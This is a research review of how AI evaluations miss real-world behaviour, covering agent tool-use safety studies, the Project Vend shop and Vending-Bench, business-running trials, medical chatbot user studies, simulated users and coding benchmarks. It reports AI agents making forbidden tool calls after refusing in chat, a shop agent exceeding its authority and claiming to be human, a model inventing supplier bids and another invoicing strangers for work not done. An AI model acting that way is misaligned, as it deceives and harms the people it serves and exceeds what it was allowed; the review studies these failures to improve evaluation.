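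Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Most of this lead came from the 74% of runs in which Claude used no tools. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Using no tools is often the right response to an improper request, but it doesn't show that a model can tell a permitted call from a forbidden one.

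The researchers also tried software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but fewer planted details reached the user. The harm an agent does therefore depends partly on what the surrounding system permits, which no test of the model alone can measure.

### The same request with and without tools

In October 2026, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues) tested whether a refusal in chat predicts safe behaviour once the model has tools. The study used 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three. The prompts in each group made the same request in plain chat, with tools and ordinary wording, and with tools and added pressure. Half the groups were harmful, so each of the five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) was tested on 384 harmful groups. The study used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls and Claude Opus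 5 to judge whether a chat reply was a refusal.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Write T_R for the set of harmful groups in which the model refused in chat, and m for the tool setting, either ordinary or pressured. Then

Δₘ = |{t ∈ T_R : unsafeₘ(t)}| / |T_R|

where the upright bars mean "the number of". In words, it is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 150/289, or 0.52.

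This differs from the GAP measure, which counts runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable. The table gives the results for ordinary wording. Its last column follows from the published rates but isn't in the paper.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, requests not refused in chat |
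|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |

All five models were less likely to make an unsafe tool call on requests they had refused in chat than on requests they hadn't. The risk was about half as high for Llama, but for Qwen it fell only from 62% to 52%, so a chat refusal was a weak predictor of what Qwen would do with tools.

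Chat refusals were a worse guide for choosing between models. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often, yet Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe tool calls. Command R refused less often than either but made the fewest unsafe calls, partly because it used its tools so little. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

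Added pressure raised the divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral but didn't raise it for the other three, so most of the divergence already occurred under ordinary wording. Standing instructions made more difference. Safety reminders cut the divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, compared with neutral instructions. A developer can evidently reduce the problem with little effort in some models, but has to test with tools to find out which.

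### A weaker internal signal

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly shapes the text a model writes and carries over only partly to its tool calls. Text and tool calls can't be fully separate, because the researchers' written safety instructions reduced forbidden calls in all six models.

To look for a cause inside their five models, Gupta and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and treated the difference as a signal linked to refusal. This signal was weaker in four of the models when the requests came with tools, and hardly changed in Llama. In all five models, when a run with an unsafe call was randomly paired with a run without one, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time.

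The weaker signal does not seem to be the whole cause of the unsafe calls. When the researchers restored it to its level in chat, this stopped 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of those in the other four models. The models mostly stopped by making no call rather than a safer one, and at least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe. Turning the signal up further stopped nearly all unsafe calls only at strengths that also stopped much of the harmless tool use or garbled the output.

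Removing the signal made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more, so it may not be quite what its name suggests, either. It looks useful for warning that an unsafe call is likely, at least in these models, but not for preventing one.

### Mock tools, false alarms and reworded prompts

Both studies found that a model can refuse in words and still make an unsafe call, but their percentages are a poor estimate of harm in real use. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without carrying them out. Some of the unsafe calls were for the file of patient "12345", a number the model had made up, or of a client called "client_id". A real records system would probably have returned an error. The mock tools in the other study did return data, but they returned everything they held, regardless of what was requested or who requested it.

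The fixed rules also raise some false alarms. They flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of each model's runs on harmless requests in the newer study and 3.8% of all such runs in the older one. Most of the false alarms in the older study came from DeepSeek. For instance, when asked to check one logging setting, it found the answer and then requested the entire configuration file, which the rules counted as exposing secrets. Errors of this size can't explain Qwen's 52%, but they matter more for Command R's 10%.

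Rewording is a harder problem. The tool prompts explicitly ask the model to use tools, while the matching chat prompts never mention them, so the comparison changes the wording along with the tools. If a model refused any given wording of a request 80% of the time, with or without tools, rewording alone would lead it to comply with 20% of the requests it had previously refused. Comparing two chat wordings of the same request would show how much of the divergence arises this way. A related result offers some reassurance. When Cartagena and Teixeira compared prompts that named a tool with prompts that only described a goal, forbidden calls differed significantly in only one of the six models.

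Both studies are also limited by the models they tested. Gupta's five models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025. The other study's six were among the best available in February 2026, but neither study tested a model from the second half of that year. Newer models still take actions that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several by Claude models with real tools, all with minimal impact. Such incident reports don't measure how often a model that refuses a request in chat carries it out when it has tools.

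### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Testing whether an agent can do a job that lasts for months is harder than defining a single forbidden call. Simulation is tempting because a real trial takes so long. OpenAI's researchers had a language model imitate the tools in replayed coding sessions, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulates a whole business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

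The original Vending-Bench led to a test with a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment, and its customers were Anthropic's staff, who messaged the model on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shop and also played the wholesaler without telling the model, so part of the test was still simulated.

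The shop lost money. The model found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones, but customers talked it into giving them discount codes and even free goods. One customer's joking request for a tungsten cube started a craze for metal cubes, which the model sold for less than it had paid. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer.

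A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the next phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The model could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to limit discounts, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

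Staff kept finding weaknesses that had little to do with stock or prices. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures. Another reported shoplifting, and the shopkeeper offered to hire them as a security officer, which it had no authority to do, for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Someone else persuaded it, without evidence, that a staff vote had gone a certain way, and it announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful.

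The better results are hard to attribute to any one cause, because the model, tools and instructions all changed, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Months of real sales in one office were therefore a poor guide to what would happen in another, where the customers were new to the system and determined.

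Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that by June 2026 the office shop was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". He doubted that humans could do much better. This is the operator's own assessment of a shop whose staff had spent a year finding its faults.

Project Vend didn't run rival models side by side, so it can't show whether Vending-Bench ranks models correctly. But it helped show what a simulation should contain. The second version of the benchmark draws on lessons from real deployments and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The simulation can also reveal misconduct that its score doesn't measure. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids in a run that ended with what was then a record balance, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

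Frontier models have done far worse at starting real businesses. Bottleneck Labs gave seven of them $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). In 72 hours they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and most of the models were idle most of the time.

Andon Labs ran a similar test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in December 2026 with stricter rules, including a ban on unsolicited messages. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money over 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, but it sold nothing and spent little. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203. Three days is very little time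 for a new business to find customers, so GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first mostly by doing the least, much as Command R did well on a count of unsafe calls.

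## The person who asks, reads and decides

An agent can change a database by itself, but a chatbot's advice usually has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A text-only evaluation leaves out these users' part in the exchange.

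### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Most participants read two of ten medical scenarios, each written as though it was happening to them. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

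Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, drew up lists of relevant conditions. Participants got credit for naming at least one condition on the list. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, so people had to work out which facts mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

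The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios with no user involved. The table compares those results with what the models mentioned in conversations with participants.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Best course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

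On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of at most about 48%.

The gap between the models and their users was smaller for the course of action, which matters more to a patient. The models alone chose the best option 56.3% of the time on average, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases. The control group did about as well as the users. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

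In this experiment, people did at least as well with a search engine as with a chatbot. A health service that looked only at the models' scores would instead expect a chatbot to help the public a great deal.

### Where the right answers were lost

Averaged over the three models, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell from 94.9% for the model alone to 68.6% in conversation, and then to less than 34.5% in participants' answers. So about half of the correct suggestions that reached the screen never reached the final answer. (The true loss may be a little larger, since some participants could have named a condition that the model hadn't mentioned.)

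Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two other participants used similar words to describe symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, so the model may have been responding to a real difference, although the researchers present its answers as inconsistent. A doctor would have asked the first person whether the headache came on suddenly.

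The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number to a user in Britain. In two others, the model first suggested something correct, then added wrong suggestions when the user gave more details.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

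*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small rating study, suggests why. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. If that holds more widely, developers who improve a model's ratings from physicians could make its answers less useful to patients.

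The ranking of the three models in Bean and colleagues' study also changed from one stage to the next. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions on its own and the best in conversation, yet its users then named the fewest relevant conditions. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six points, so some of this reordering may be due to chance.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

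The experiment with people took nearly two months. Bean and colleagues also checked whether two quicker kinds of test would have predicted its results.

They first tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, that mentioned the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with how well people did on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Noise may account for some of the missing correlation, because a few topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single question moved the score by 17 points. But noise can't explain why the exam scores were so much higher than the users' scores.

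The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patients. They gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each assistant in plain language. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best course of action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the best course of action or none did.

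The researchers fitted a line predicting real users' accuracy on each scenario from simulated users' accuracy, to see whether the simulation at least identified the harder scenarios. A coefficient of 1 would mean that where simulated users scored 10 points higher, real users tended to score 10 points higher too, while a coefficient of 0 would mean no relationship.

| Assistant | Coefficient, course of action | Coefficient, relevant conditions |
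|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The figures for the course of action aren't quite as bad as they look. Suppose simulated users scored 0% on five scenarios where real people scored 30%, and 100% on five where real people scored 60%. The simulation would separate the hard scenarios from the easy ones perfectly, but the coefficient would be only 0.3. This argument doesn't apply to the relevant conditions, where the simulated results were useless for predicting real people's results.

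### Invented symptoms and older models

None of the participants was ill, and each earned only £2.25. Somebody with a real headache might describe it better than somebody who has just read about one, or might be too frightened to describe it well. But the control group was in the same position, so the artificial setting doesn't easily explain why that group did better at naming conditions. Naming a condition is also only a surrogate for getting the right care, since a patient can go to hospital in time without knowing what the illness is called.

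The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users will benefit.

OpenAI made a different objection to a test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health product it launched in January 2026, saying that people are supposed to ask follow-up questions and give more context (Advisory Board, 2026). Researchers had presented the product with 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, according to the abstract in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. OpenAI's criticism is fair, because the test had no real users and was itself a text-only evaluation.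 But Bean and colleagues' participants could send as many messages as they liked, and many still left out important facts.

A model could make up for this by asking better questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) describe a July 2026 test of three models that approximated ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that each opened with a vague message, such as one from a patient who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 first replies did this.

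Getting the models to ask the right question was harder. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which made the case a possible emergency. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply. The study is a small demonstration with one run per case, but results on CARE-BENCH, a text benchmark of 11 models, were similar. When the correct response was to ask for more information, models with a brief safety instruction did so only 33.5% of the time.

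In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a Google assistant that asks for context before answering health questions. In a randomised, blinded comparison, users rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary assistant. Those ratings don't show whether users made better decisions.

Clarifying questions may even make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, and made some of its replies break requirements the user had stated. People who were asked clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied. But they also spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the decision the question had been about. An assistant that interviews patients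 well might therefore obtain the missing symptoms but leave patients less likely to notice bad advice, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem.

Only a trial that measures people's decisions can show the net result of these effects. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial with 6,360 participants, compared AI assistance with ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not yet appear to be public.

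### When users gain

AI assistance has clearly helped people in other experiments. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, most of them around their eighth semester. Those who used a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. In one case about a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did. These students already knew which findings matter and what the names of the diseases mean, so the result tells us little about patients. (Qualified clinicians who use AI at work have different problems again.)

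Members of the public can gain too, at least on exam questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how well people alone, a model alone, and people with the model's help answered 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from the MMLU benchmark. The models were GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

Some participants answered each question by themselves before asking the model. The model's help led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to replace 10% of their right answers with wrong ones. At these rates, someone who would get 50 out of 100 questions right alone would get 72 right with the model, keeping 45 of the original 50 and gaining 27 others.

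A model's own score was a poor guide to how much it helped people. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone. Their users' scores differed by only 9 points when people used the model from the start, and by 5 points when people tried the question themselves first. A company choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one might reasonably decide that 5 points aren't worth the extra price.

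The models' accuracy on individual questions also correlated at only 0.45 with the accuracy of people who went straight to the models. If people had simply reproduced the models' performance, the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94, allowing for random variation. Chang and colleagues found that only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the user asked the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it. Many users asked a related but vaguer question, for instance by leaving out a number. When users submitted wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own, it had given them the correct answer in only 36% of the conversations.

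Part of the mismatch came from the format of the text test. When the models could reply only with a letter from A to D, their scores differed from their users' scores by 21 points on average. When they could write freely, as a chatbot does, the difference fell to 10 points. So developers can get a better estimate without recruiting anyone, though it will still be fairly inaccurate.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the medical experiment. ChatBench participants had a complete question and four possible answers in front of them, and could check some of the model's working. Bean and colleagues' participants had to pick out the important symptoms from a story, with no list of diseases to choose from.

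### Simulated customers

Chang and colleagues also used ChatBench's conversations with real people to build a better simulated user. They trained GPT-4o on the conversations for 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 when the assistant was GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when it was Llama. The gain matters less for Llama because its own accuracy when it wrote freely already had a correlation of 0.61 with its users' accuracy.

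Developers rely more heavily on simulated users when they test agents. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants to return an order or change a flight, and an agent tries to help. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people who acted out the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

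The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to volunteer all the details at once and rarely got annoyed. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. When the researchers told one simulator how people behave, some features of its conversation became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

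People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic grader. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it had marked as passes were failures or only partly successful. People aren't always right either, since a customer can't see the company's database.

The choice of simulator matters as well. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same agent and found that its success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. To measure how far the simulation was from reality, they used

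E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. In words, E is the average gap between the two success rates, regardless of direction.

For US participants, E was 15.1 percentage points. It was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers (39.4%) than with SAE speakers (50.6%). A test with a single simulated customer would not have shown this difference.

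The simulation underestimated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some of the moderate ones. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, its success rate with US participants was 39.0%.

The first of these gaps may be partly an artefact of how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed in all five simulated runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the "impossible" tasks were therefore probably just difficult. This doesn't explain the gap on the moderate tasks, where people did worse than the simulation.

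In each study, the human participants used only one agent. The results therefore show that an agent's scores differ between simulated and real customers, but they can't show whether tests with simulated customers would rank competing agents in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. This seems a good compromise for customer service, where mistakes are usually easy to fix.

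### Personal accounts and histories

People increasingly use chatbots that remember things about them, but standard tests ask every question without any information about the user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models through the API, with no user history.

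Replies varied more in personal accounts than through the API for all nine prompts that asked for recommendations. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of API replies but only 35% of those from personal accounts, and Patagonia fell from 91% to 37%. Recommendations ought to differ between people, but it is more worrying that answers to two medical exam questions also varied more in personal accounts. The answers users received to one of these questions included all four options. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this doesn't show how often personal histories change factual answers in general.

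The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of those histories, because a chat website differs from the API in other ways, such as its system prompt. To test that effect more directly, Wang and colleagues added invented user profiles or other people's past conversations to their API requests. On a set of 514 exam questions, Gemini consistently scored lower with these additions than without them, which suggests that a user's history can affect accuracy by itself.

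Wang and colleagues argue that this variation is large enough to completely reorder a leaderboard where the top five models are within 3.7 points of one another. The order would change only if histories affected some models more than others, and the researchers tested only two models, which is too few to tell whether that happens.

Invented profiles are an easy way to look for answers that standard tests miss, and they don't require access to anyone's private conversations. But they tended to produce even more varied recommendations than real accounts did, so a developer would need some real data to adjust the profiles.

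### The same advice for different people

The same reply can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Daily ibuprofen is risky for the woman who takes blood pressure tablets, but a grader who saw only her question about her knee would have no reason to mark down a reply that approved it.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with questions about health and money. People with professional experience in each field invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be ill, short of money and isolated. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without information about the user. A grader then rated each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it.

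Without the profile, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". With the profile, the same replies scored 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable users but only about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable. The pattern held for all three models and both subjects.

The grader was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers did not check its ratings against those of human experts. A grader that reads a long list of someone's troubles may mark down any advice, harmful or not. The two-point drop is therefore a reason to have doctors and financial advisers repeat the exercise, but it is not an estimate of how many people bad advice has hurt. The ibuprofen example does show that the idea behind the exercise is sound.

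Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve the problem themselves by giving more information. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but it remained about a point below the score from the grader that wasn't given the profile.

The researchers also asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice, and asked regular chatbot users which facts they would probably mention. For health questions, the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts. This is encouraging, but people may not mention what they predict they will, and the facts were general ones such as age and income. Bean and colleagues' participants had the relevant symptoms written in front of them, and about half still left some out of their first message.

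An average safety score can hide a serious problem for a minority of users. If a reply scores 5 for nine users in ten and 3 for the tenth, its average is 4.8, which a developer would probably treat as safe. Reporting the scores for vulnerable users separately would take almost no extra work once a developer has written the profiles, and would at least show where to test with real people first.

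## Workplaces: code review and clinics

At work, a model's output usually goes to a trained person who can check, correct or ignore it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a headache at home decides alone what to do with the answer. Researchers have studied this kind of workplace review most closely in software projects and clinics, where reviewers leave records of what they did with the output.

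### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time one of the most widely used tests of AI programming. It consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. An AI agent gets the problem report and the code from before the problem was fixed, then writes a change. The problem counts as solved if the change passes a set of automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone who looks after the code) would also read the change before merging it into the official version.

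In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes on GitHub, much as they would review real ones. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main comparison used only changes that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted every change that failed them as a rejection.

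Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who didn't know which changes people had written, accepted 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. Its published averages imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives 34%, which is 24 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

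The level gap is real, but its size is uncertain because the baseline comes from only 47 changes. The baseline's margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR's own intervals don't include. If the true baseline were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it was badly written (for example, long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions), it broke other code, or it didn't properly fix the reported problem, which the tests were supposed to check. When METR asked instead whether a change was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the scores were still only about half the test scores, so the maintainers weren't objecting only to minor flaws.

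The automatic tests and the maintainers may also rank models differently. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 came second on the automatic tests, with 39 minutes against 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its estimate was only about 2 minutes when based on the maintainers' decisions, no better than the oldest model's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 8. These estimates are rough because few problems in the benchmark take long. But METR also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models, which a team choosing by test scores would not have known.

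METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might well fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked on old problems without their usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The finding concerns how people read the benchmark, since a score of 60% doesn't mean that an agent can take over 60% of a project's problems unaided.

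### Developers who were slower, and developers who refused to take part

In a randomised trial from February to June 2025, METR found a mismatch between benchmark results and real work. The best models could then solve roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified problems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

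That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers both estimates unreliable.

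The study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

Holding back tasks can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 40 hours to 30. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI makes no difference, the experiment will find no benefit. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task. In-context testing is usually the best evidence available, but here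 it became less informative as the product became more popular. METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up by early 2026 but can't say by how much.

The 2025 slowdown also applied to an unusual group of developers, who were working on large projects they knew extremely well. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised average productivity by 26%. Junior developers gained most, and senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing measurable.

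Even when AI makes individuals more productive, their organisation may not benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but time spent on reviews, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may explain part of the pattern. But a review backlog is an obvious danger. If AI helps ten developers write eight changes a week each instead of five, and their senior colleagues have time to review only 50, the backlog grows by 30 changes every week.

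### Putting the maintainer's standards into the test

Automatic tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company gave up on two benchmarks, first SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified no longer provided a meaningful signal because its design was flawed and its problems had leaked into training data, so it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

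OpenAI then had software agents and experienced engineers audit SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete ones. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or having seen the answers. OpenAI says the flaws arose because developers wrote the problem reports and tests for one another, often during long discussions, and never meant them to be used as standalone exam questions.

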